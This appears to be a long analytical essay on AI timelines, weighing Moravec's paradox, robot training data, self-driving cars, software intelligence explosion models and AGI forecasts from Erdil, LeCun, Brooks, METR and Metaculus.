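Companies are trying three ways around the shortage, the cheapest of which is to train on video of people. At the upload rate LeCun cites, YouTube would gain 1.3 billion hours of video in less than five years. Most of it doesn't show hands at work, and the video that does show them doesn't record the forces they apply. Video can still teach a network how scenes change, as it did for V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4, but the network also needs some recordings that include the actions.

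A robot can practise in simulation any number of times without breaking real objects. This has worked well for walking, where the important contacts are between feet and the ground. A wet sponge or a heap of clothes is much harder to simulate accurately enough for a robot to rely on the result. Language models may speed up the work. Google DeepMind now uses Gemini 4 Argon to turn real situations into simulated training scenes and to analyse why a robot failed.

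The third approach is to collect data from robots that are already working. Ten thousand robots active for 16 hours a day would need about 22 years to record 1.3 billion hours, while a million robots would need less than three months. But nobody will buy a million robots until they are useful. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for a narrow job, then letting them collect data while they earn money. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting robots do this. Tau Robotics avoids the same problem by having people operate its cleaning robots remotely.

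The shortage may also matter less than the ratio suggests. Parada reports that a version of the July Gemini model could adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, and the language models in Artificial Analysis's test had only five practice episodes per task. Both systems had prior training, and if pretraining on text, images and video already provides most of what a robot needs to know, the missing data may amount to much less than a billion hours. The dishwasher and laundry results suggest that the missing data is about contact between hand and object, which is also where video and simulation are weakest.

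### Self-driving cars, the longest trial

Driving is a longer-running test of machine learning in the physical world than any household task. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving companies have needed far more. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 800,000 hours, or 40,000 times the teenager's practice.

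The comparison is a little unfair to the cars. The teenager already has some 17 years' experience of seeing and moving, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. Waymo also has to teach the skill only once, because every car can run the same software. LeCun is right that people learn from far fewer examples, but very inefficient training can still be worthwhile for a company if it produces thousands of good drivers.

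Waymo's cars seem to drive well. By September 2025 they had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and in February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. According to the company's own comparison, over those 127 million miles the cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The record on deaths was less conclusive, because at the American rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been expected to cause only one or two over that distance.

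The cars still depend on people. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the most important measure of self-driving, because it determines whether the service can make a profit. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections across the city, and Waymo had to suspend its service.

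This weakness would not have shown up in average figures. If one car in a hundred needs help at any moment, a small team can look after a large fleet, as long as the cars need help at different times. A power cut, a storm or a faulty update affects them all at once. The same would be true of a million household robots, each in a different kitchen.

Waymo also uses an app called Honk to pay people on the street about $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. This fits Moravec's paradox, since the car can drive itself across a city but needs a person to shut its door.

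Driving is easier to automate than housework in at least two respects. People control a car through a wheel and two pedals, so a computer can record exactly what a driver did, whereas a video of someone washing up doesn't show what their muscles did. A robot in a kitchen also has to touch things constantly, while a car should touch only the road.

Household robots have an advantage over self-driving cars because most of their mistakes do little harm. People would tolerate a robot that dropped one plate in a thousand, but not a car that hit a pedestrian on one trip in a thousand. Robots may therefore be ready to tidy kitchens at a level of reliability that Waymo could never have accepted for its cars. Helping a frail person out of the bath would need a standard much closer to Waymo's.

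## Whether AI must master the physical world before it transforms it

Even if Brooks and LeCun are both right about intelligence, that may not much affect how soon AI transforms the physical world. People do AI research on computers, mostly by writing code and running experiments, and language models are already good at much of that work. If AI systems could do all of it, they could design better AI systems, which could then work out how to control robots. On this view, an AI system could invent a way for robots to learn physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, without being able to do those tasks itself.

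### Research that speeds itself up

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, presents this argument as a story. An AI company automates programming, then the rest of AI research, and soon has systems far better at research than any person. Robots come later, when superintelligent systems design them and organize their mass production. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the co-authors tried to choose the most likely course for the main events, then had to fill in many details they knew were unlikely. Rejecting those details therefore doesn't require rejecting the argument.

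Few people now think this could happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time, but it could still take only months, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought call this a software intelligence explosion, because the software improves while the stock of chips stays the same.

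Whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, but the next improvement also takes more work. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2 to the power (1 − *r*)/*r* times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of 12 months, the next ones would take:

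| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When *r* is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work, so automating research isn't enough to cause an explosion. When *r* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so something it leaves out must eventually stop the process.

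### Erdil's reply

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated about a 10% chance of a software explosion within a decade. He defined it as algorithmic progress running ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He has worked on several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves and thinks researchers understand the concept poorly.

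Erdil doubts that AI will automate AI research much sooner than other office work, because a researcher does more than write code and reason about results. One piece of evidence for this is that GPT-6 Astra spoiled a pilot experiment at Epoch AI.

He also argues that ideas need testing, which takes computing power and data. Many important innovations work only in very large models, so a laboratory can't find them by running a great many small experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that shows how much this could matter:

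software progress ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵.

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. If *C* stays the same, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 45 times as fast. If *r* is calculated using this mixture of labour and computing power as the research effort, it has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to keep accelerating.

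Even this formula favours the software explosion, because in it enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If research instead needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, additional researchers soon add nothing. The same limit can arise within one person's job. A discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa of METR describes a job where coding takes half the time. If the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding at most doubles useful output.

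Erdil expects Moravec's paradox to hold agents back as well. He estimated that computers might be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink further as it takes on whole jobs. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 32.5 minutes to follow an instruction in RoboColiseum, which fits that trend.

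He therefore assumed that the first systems able to do all remote work would need at least as much computation as the brains of the people they replace. At his figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about 4 million brains.

That comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI could quickly replace every office worker, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI research could be automated. Four million additional workers would hardly change the world's workforce, but they would greatly outnumber the researchers at the leading laboratories. Because the laboratories also need chips for experiments, the bottleneck in computing power is the more important part of Erdil's case.

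### What the laboratories report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the faster pace of releases, but he did not claim that the process runs without people. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the company's researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models.

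Both statements could be true. AI may do a large share of the work on each new model without making models improve faster, if each improvement takes more work than the last. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, but the number of releases doesn't measure how fast capabilities are growing. An executive promoting new models also has more reason to emphasize AI's contribution than a team writing a safety report does.

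More detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

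Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

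Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that also speeds up progress. Counting this computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research computing would double the speed of progress, but doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast.

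In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power. If Tadepalli is right, the second condition is in doubt.

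Another possible measure of progress is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December, a month after OpenAI published its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that laboratories must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and considers whether limits based on loss could help prevent that. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so it wouldn't reflect any acceleration at that stage.

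METR's estimate of a doubling in speed is far below the tenfold acceleration in Erdil's definition of a software explosion, so it doesn't show that one has begun. But it does count against his prediction that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, which hasn't happened. He could still reply that METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest.

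### The work that needs hands

Suppose AI became able to do every office job instantly but could do nothing else. Someone would still have to lay bricks, wire houses and turn patients over in bed. Erdil cites a 2020 study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, which found that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. If a share *p* of all work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest keeps its old pace, the whole runs

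1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

times as fast. With *p* = 0.46 and *k* = 10, that is 1.71. If *k* is infinite, so that office work takes no time at all, it is 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.85. Instant office work would therefore less than double the output of an economy that went on making the same things in the same way.

Even the limit of 1.85 may be too high. It assumes that former office workers take up the remaining jobs. If accountants don't become electricians, the number of houses that get wired stays the same. The calculation also leaves out buildings and machines. Wages make up only about 60% of US output, so remote work accounts for about 27.6% of it (0.6 × 0.46). If buildings and machines can't work any faster either, the limit falls to 1/(1 − 0.276), or 1.38.

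The limit could also be much too low, because AI can change how people do physical work. AI could tell a mechanic through an earpiece which bolt to loosen, so that someone with little training could do a skilled repair, or it could schedule a building site so that no crew has to wait for another. It could also design robots that take over some of the work. The following figures are illustrative, and they assume that there are enough machines, materials and energy:

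| What AI changes | Human work left per unit of output | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Office work becomes instant | 0.54 | 1.85 |
| AI also directs people, who do physical work twice as fast | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Robots then take over half of the remaining work | 0.135 | 7.4 |
| Robots take over 90% of it instead | 0.027 | 37 |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that a few tasks AI can't do would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

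AI could transform software, mathematics and much of science without any physical skill, and it could speed up physical work to some extent by directing people. But the calculation implies that increases of tenfold or more require machines to do most of the manual work, so people or AI would have to solve the problem Moravec described.

### Robots that build robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could grow once machines did all its work. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If factories could build robots to staff them, owners could reinvest most of the output in more factories and robots. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest growth those quantities allow.

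Physical output could double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods. Allowing for construction delays, it would double in well under two years. If people reinvested half of the output and consumed the rest, doubling would take 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes few robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

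These estimates depend on robots working about as well as people. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. A robot that worked at a tenth of a person's speed would need about 14 months, not counting the cost of the chips that control it. If someone had to rescue it several times a day, it might never pay for itself.

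In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought consider still faster growth. They describe three phases, in which people first work under AI direction, then robots and factories reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing places individual atoms. They also discuss the case for output that doubles every week and the natural resources that could limit it. Going from 1 million robots to 8 billion takes 13 doublings, which would take 13 years at one a year or three months at one a week. Weekly doubling would presumably need third-phase technology, which nobody has built, whereas Binder's estimate starts from existing factories.

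Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One possible reason, based on Binder's model, is that software growth requires new ideas, which may become harder to find, while a second robot factory can reuse the plans of the first. Reusing plans makes robot production a strong source of growth once it works, but it doesn't help build the first robot that can do a factory worker's job.

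Binder argues that AGI would supply that robot, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate machinery. People have controlled machines remotely since the 1940s, to handle radioactive material and later to perform surgery, so existing hardware can do skilled work under competent control. Tau Robotics' operators also work remotely, so an AI that could do every remote job could clean an apartment through a humanoid.

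The argument is valid, but it makes physical skill a requirement for AGI. A system that proves theorems and writes code but can't steer one of Tau's humanoids can't yet do every remote job, so it would not count as AGI. Moravec's paradox could therefore delay AGI in Binder's sense, even though the definition mentions only remote work.

The route through automated AI research avoids this difficulty because it needs AI that is good at research, not at every remote job. Such AI might well find better ways to train robots. People learn physical skills from far fewer examples than robots need, so better methods must be possible. If the AI found a method that needed a hundredth of the data language models have had, 10,000 robots could collect enough in less than three months instead of 22 years.

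But an automated researcher could not replace missing measurements by thinking more. It would still have to run physical trials to learn how a wet plate slips between rubber fingers, and those trials would happen in real time. Brooks's argument about touch therefore still holds as a claim about the need for experiments. How much the experiments delay robots depends on how many trials are needed and how many robots can practise at once.

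### Evidence that would favour each side

The clearest evidence for a software explosion would be models improving at an increasing rate while a laboratory's computing power for research stayed flat. If progress slowed whenever chips ran short, Erdil's explanation would fit better. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides its computing power. If several laboratories did the same, outsiders could check whether Tadepalli's correction applies elsewhere.

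If the acceleration extended to work without clear answers, so that models began to choose good experiments and notice their own spoiled results, it would be harder to argue that a researcher's job is as difficult to automate as office work in general. Erdil's economic argument could be tested against AI revenue. He estimated in 2025 that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per chip equivalent to an Nvidia H100, roughly the world's economic output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. A large and lasting rise before AI had automated most of the economy would contradict his expectation.

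For robots, the most informative experiment would keep the same machines and recordings and change only the training method. If AI-designed methods turned robots that rarely succeed at loading a dishwasher into ones that do it reliably, the need for physical data would look like a small obstacle. It would look much larger if every new manual skill still required its own large collection of recordings. Growth of the kind Binder describes would also be visible in factories, as a steady fall in the hours of human work needed to build each new robot.

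## How these views lengthen timelines, and by how much

People who accept some part of the embodied or world-model view usually expect advanced AI later than people who reject it. The delay can come from four sources:

- **A missing idea.** Current methods can't reach the goal, so researchers first have to find something new.
- **A physical target.** The forecast covers manual work, which robots do badly.
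- **Slow inputs.** The methods are good enough, but robots, recordings and chips take years to accumulate.
- **Slow deployment.** The machines exist, but people take decades to build enough of them and reorganize work around them.

Brooks, LeCun and Erdil rely on different combinations of these:

| | Brooks | LeCun | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing idea | Yes, for skilful hands and lasting memory | Yes, his main argument | No single one |
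| Physical target | Yes, his latest dates are for robots | Partly, since he counts coping with a new kitchen as intelligence | No, he forecasts remote work |
| Slow inputs | Yes, data on touch | Hardly, since video is plentiful | Yes, chips and data |
| Slow deployment | Yes, decades | Not part of his argument | Partly, since he expects AI revenue to grow more slowly |

The total delay depends on how much the individual delays overlap. If an idea takes 10 years to find and a large stock of robots takes 15 years to build, the wait is 15 years when both happen at once. It is 25 years if nobody buys the robots until the idea makes them useful.

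### If an idea is missing

A forecaster who isn't sure whether LeCun is right can average over both possibilities. Suppose current methods are enough with probability *p*, and that AI then reaches the goal after a median of 4 years. If they are not enough, the median is 20 years. Suppose also that within each case, the chance of arrival in the coming year never changes as long as AI has not yet arrived. The probability that it has still not arrived after *t* years is then

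*p* × 2^(−*t*/4) + (1 − *p*) × 2^(−*t*/20).

The overall median is the time at which this probability falls to 0.5. With *p* = 0.5, the median is about 8 years, since the probability is then 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.76, or about 0.5.

| Probability that current methods are enough | 25% chance of arrival within | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 8 years | 21 years |
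| 0.2 | 5 years | 14.5 years | 34 years |

The 4 and 20 years are illustrative figures that nobody has measured. Lowering *p* from 0.8 to 0.2 nearly triples the median but delays the 25% date by only three years. On these numbers, even someone who thinks LeCun is 80% likely to be right should put a 25% chance on arrival within about five years.

The time it takes to find the idea mainly affects the sceptic's median. If the search takes 40 years instead of 20, the median rises from 14.5 years to 27 for a sceptic with a *p* of 0.2, but by only about three months when *p* is 0.8. If AI shortened the search to 10 years, the sceptic's median would fall from 14.5 years to about 8. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before, which makes a shorter search a serious possibility, although METR looked at well-specified tasks and the search for a new idea isn't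 well specified.

The absence of an arrival is also evidence. Someone who starts with *p* = 0.5 should lower it to about 0.36 after four years without one, and to 0.25 after eight.

LeCun would choose a low *p*. He has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people, but he disagrees with the builders of language models about the path and the date. He has said much more about the path, and his 2022 paper proposed a design without a schedule. At Brown he said that researchers might be convinced of a good path within five years, by 2031, at the very best. Human-level AI would come some time after that, and he gave no latest date. Dina reports that he said again in Paris in July that LLMs will not lead to real intelligence.

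LeCun's view of the path has stayed the same since 2022, but his description of LLMs has changed. In Seoul in October, he said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). These exceptions are large because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. He has in effect granted that LLMs can do original work in the fields where someone would look for the missing idea. He still expects AI to advance gradually, one field at a time, and said robots will need a completely new kind of AI to do things nobody trained them to do.

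### Whether robots count

A definition of AGI that includes physical work should produce later forecasts than one that leaves it out. The definition that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, for example, leaves movement out. The forecasting site Metaculus has a weaker and a stronger question about AGI. The stronger one requires general robotic abilities, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and the weaker one does not. In July 2026, users' combined forecasts were as follows:

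| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AGI, no robots | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Stronger AGI, with robots | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The gap is 18 months at the early end, just over three years at the median, and nearly seven years at the late end. This probably overstates the effect of including robots, because the stronger question also sets three other conditions. These forecasters therefore expect requiring physical skill to add only a few years to the timeline.

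Metaculus forecasts also change a lot. In 2020 the median for the stronger question was about 50 years away. In February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than a year before, and by July it was earlier again, at 2030. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for the weaker question, which has now passed. The July figures predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the autumn's rapid progress in robotics.

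80,000 Hours considers the stronger definition too strict because it includes robots, and too lenient because it doesn't require long independent work or new scientific insights. A system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecasting site's users also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their forecasts earlier.

A different group of forecasters gave much later dates for a goal that doesn't require robots. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that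 most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts' date is about 20 years later than Metaculus's date for AGI with robots. This is partly because the experts were forecasting when a panel would agree that AI had met a very high standard, which could be later than when AI met it. But the experts may also underestimate how fast AI will improve. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The experts' median forecast had the figure reaching eight hours in 2030, but at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original study, growing from 3.1 to eight hours would take about ten months.

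An older survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect forecasts. In 2023, thousands of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that could do every task better or more cheaply than people, but only a 20% chance that AI could automate all occupations by 2079. Both questions cover physical work, so the difficulty of robotics can't explain the gap. 80,000 Hours points out that occupations are bundles of tasks, and suggests that the researchers may have been thinking of jobs, such as being a priest, that people will want a human to do, or may not have thought carefully.

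| Forecast | Does physical work count? | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker AGI (July 2026) | No | 2027 |
| Metaculus, stronger AGI (July 2026) | Yes | 2030 |
| Erdil, all remote work (2025) | No | About 2045 |
| AI researchers, every task (2023) | Yes | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | No | 2050, if before 2100 |

Whether a definition of AGI includes physical work affects these dates much less than who is forecasting and how demanding the rest of the definition is, and it does not determine their order. It makes sense to check those other two factors before attributing a gap between two AGI forecasts to Moravec's paradox.

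The paradox may still help correct old forecasts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the predictions of an earlier survey of AI experts. The experts' median date for machines folding laundry was 2021, but machines still couldn't do it to the survey's standard when Asterisk checked. Simple Python programming arrived earlier than they expected. Both errors are in the direction Moravec would have predicted, although two tasks are not much evidence.

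### Erdil's twenty years

Erdil's timeline is long even though it excludes manual work. In April 2025, he estimated a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it would take 10 years or less. He supported this estimate with two calculations.

One forecast, by Erdil, extrapolates Nvidia's revenue as a measure of AI's economic importance. If that revenue kept growing at its recent rate, in seven or eight years it would reach about $20 trillion a year, which is Erdil's estimate of what people around the world earn for work they could do remotely. But very fast growth rarely lasts. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil therefore preferred a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

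He wrote that the exact percentage didn't matter to his conclusion, because any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades. That is too strong. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and seven and a half doublings are necessary:

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 30% | 32 |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, so the conclusion depends on a severe slowdown. The history of the internet gives some reason to expect a severe one, but it is a single case.

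The other calculation starts from his figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second to match one human brain. He calculated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on computing could provide 10²⁶ operations per second, about ten times the total for all human brains. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so the supply would have to double about every 16 months to reach 10²⁶ by then.

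But most people don't do remote work. If a billion people do, AI would need only 10²⁴ operations per second to match their brains, and at the same rate of growth there would be enough chips after about 11 years. Erdil's assumptions are compatible with a date in the mid-2030s, which he considered possible but unlikely. His estimate would still be late if AI needed far more computation than a brain, as it still does for some physical tasks.

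### Brooks's four time scales

The remaining delay begins once a technology works. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds:

| Process | Time it takes | One of Brooks's examples |
|---|---|---|
| An idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from a model of a neuron in 1943 to success at labelling images in 2012 |
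| Hype spreads | Very little | Advertisements for AI agents, which went from none to nearly every San Francisco bus with an AI advertisement after mid-2025 |
| A finished product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969, and its free successor Linux, which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

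The first process affects the calculation about a missing idea, which allowed the idea to turn up and work tomorrow. Suppose instead that the idea can't produce the required AI for at least 10 years, but the median is still 20. With *p* = 0.5, the overall median rises from 8 years to 12. However, the 10 years may already have begun. If LeCun's 2022 design contains the missing idea, Brooks's range implies a solid demonstration between 2032 and 2042. Brooks predicted in 2018 that AI's next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he has noted that the key paper behind LLMs had already appeared by then.

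The rapid adoption of chatbots counts against the 20 years that Brooks allows for software. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within about three years chatbots were everyday tools for a very large number of people. By April 2026, AI was generating three-quarters of Google's new code. Google is an unusual customer, because it makes its own AI and employs many programmers, but it went beyond trying out a new product and changed how it writes most of its software in under four years.

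Brooks could reply that most businesses have not reorganized themselves around AI, and that trying a chatbot is much easier than trusting it with payroll. That is reasonable, but it shows how much his figure depends on what counts as adoption. He dates the success of Linux from its acceptance by Microsoft, which sold a competing system and so had a strong reason to delay. If he dated the success of chatbots from their acceptance by the last important holdout, they might take 20 years too.

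When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, Brooks replied that there is "no reason to assume that this time is different" and attributed the question to a wish to be special. Chatbots are a reason to think the cycles are getting shorter, at least for software that runs on devices people already own.

His time scale is more convincing for hardware. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots to 10 million would take 21 years. If the number doubled every year, it would take 10. Waymo can operate about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, using technology that goes back to research like the self-driving car Brooks saw in a talk in 1987.

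Brooks overstates the point in one case, though. A humanoid company's chief executive predicted that its robots would be in 10% of American homes by 2030, and Brooks wrote that this was many orders of magnitude faster than any earlier technology had spread. There are about 130 million American households, so the prediction implies 13 million robots in roughly four years, or a little over 3 million a year. A company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes since the early 2000s, more than 2 million a year, so the number of machines would not be unprecedented. The prediction is implausible mainly because the robots are expensive and don't yet work well enough.

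*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives an idea of how long experts expect the economic effects to take once the machines work. The experts considered a scenario of rapid progress in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, they forecast economic growth of about 4% a year by 2050, and a fall in the share of American adults in the labour force from 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for about half of the fall. An economy growing at 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, while Binder calculated that a fully automated one could double in less than two years. Slow deployment could explain much of this difference. It could also be because AI surpasses people at many tasks in the scenario but not all, since a few physical tasks that still need people can limit how fast the whole economy grows.

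### Brooks's record

Brooks has put his forecasts in a form that other people can check. On January 1, 2018 he published a long list of predictions, most of them giving a year before which something would not happen, and he has reviewed them every year since. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, brought the list up to date:

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
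|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too early, by his own account |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | He already counts it as correct |
| A robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | Not before 2028 | He already counts it as correct |
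| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Demonstration not before 2026, affordable product not before 2035 | No demonstration by mid-2026 |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Open to dispute |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Undecided |
| A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | Not before 2048 | Undecided |

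This is a good record, but "not before" predictions are easier to get right than "by" predictions. Someone who wrote "not before 2048" next to each of the five robots in the table would also have a perfect score so far. Predictions with a latest date test Brooks's timing much better. He got the arrival of the next big thing right, although he had no idea that it would be language models. Among his undecided predictions about robots and AI, only the one about hands has a latest date, and he added "I hope!" to it.

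Brooks's missed prediction about the conversational agent was more revealing. He wrote in January that LLMs may have delayed such an agent, because they have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. Without LLMs, he thought, one might have existed by 2025, though surely with poorer language. He had expected language and memory to arrive together, but language came much earlier.

Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall, and much of that optimism was about robots. He had hoped that ageing populations in rich countries would lead governments to fund research into robot carers, but that didn't happen. He also says his dates for a home robot are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one. A late arrival can't falsify a prediction of "not before 2030", so he evidently also regards these years as rough estimates of when the products will arrive.

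A stricter judge might mark the taxi prediction wrong, because Waymo already gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week to places its passengers choose, six years before Brooks's earliest date. Brooks has not counted this as a miss. He argues that Waymo's cars aren't really driverless because they still depend on people, and he complains that one recently refused to take him to his house. These are real limitations, and Brooks applied the looser definition when it made his prediction about 50 cities harder to satisfy. But if a service counts as driverless only when it needs no human help at all, it could change how people travel decades before it meets that definition.

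His newer predictions have the same difficulty. Brooks wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He has since added that it may improve markedly by then and still be pathetic. A robot that folded laundry, loaded dishwashers and assembled furniture would transform much work, even if it couldn't light a match as quickly as the woman in Johansson's laboratory. The prediction could therefore come true even if robots had taken over much of the manual work in homes and factories.

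### Evidence that would change the dates

Erdil has come closest to stating what would change his mind. He gave a software intelligence explosion a 10% chance of happening within a decade, but said it would be about as likely as not if his arguments against it failed. These figures imply that he gave his arguments about a one-in-five chance of failing. Anyone who shares his reasoning but becomes convinced that shortages of chips and data won't hold AI research back should therefore raise the probability from 10% to about 50%, and expect remote work to be automated much sooner.

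Brooks has named outcomes that would prove him wrong, such as dexterous hands on general sale before 2030, but not the earlier signs that would lead him to move a date. He is confident that robot companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing, but less confident that learning is the wrong approach. If robots trained mainly on video became skilful at tasks that depend on touch, that would cast doubt on both of his more confident claims well before 2036. He could make his prediction easier to check by replacing "pathetic" with a list of tasks and a speed for each.

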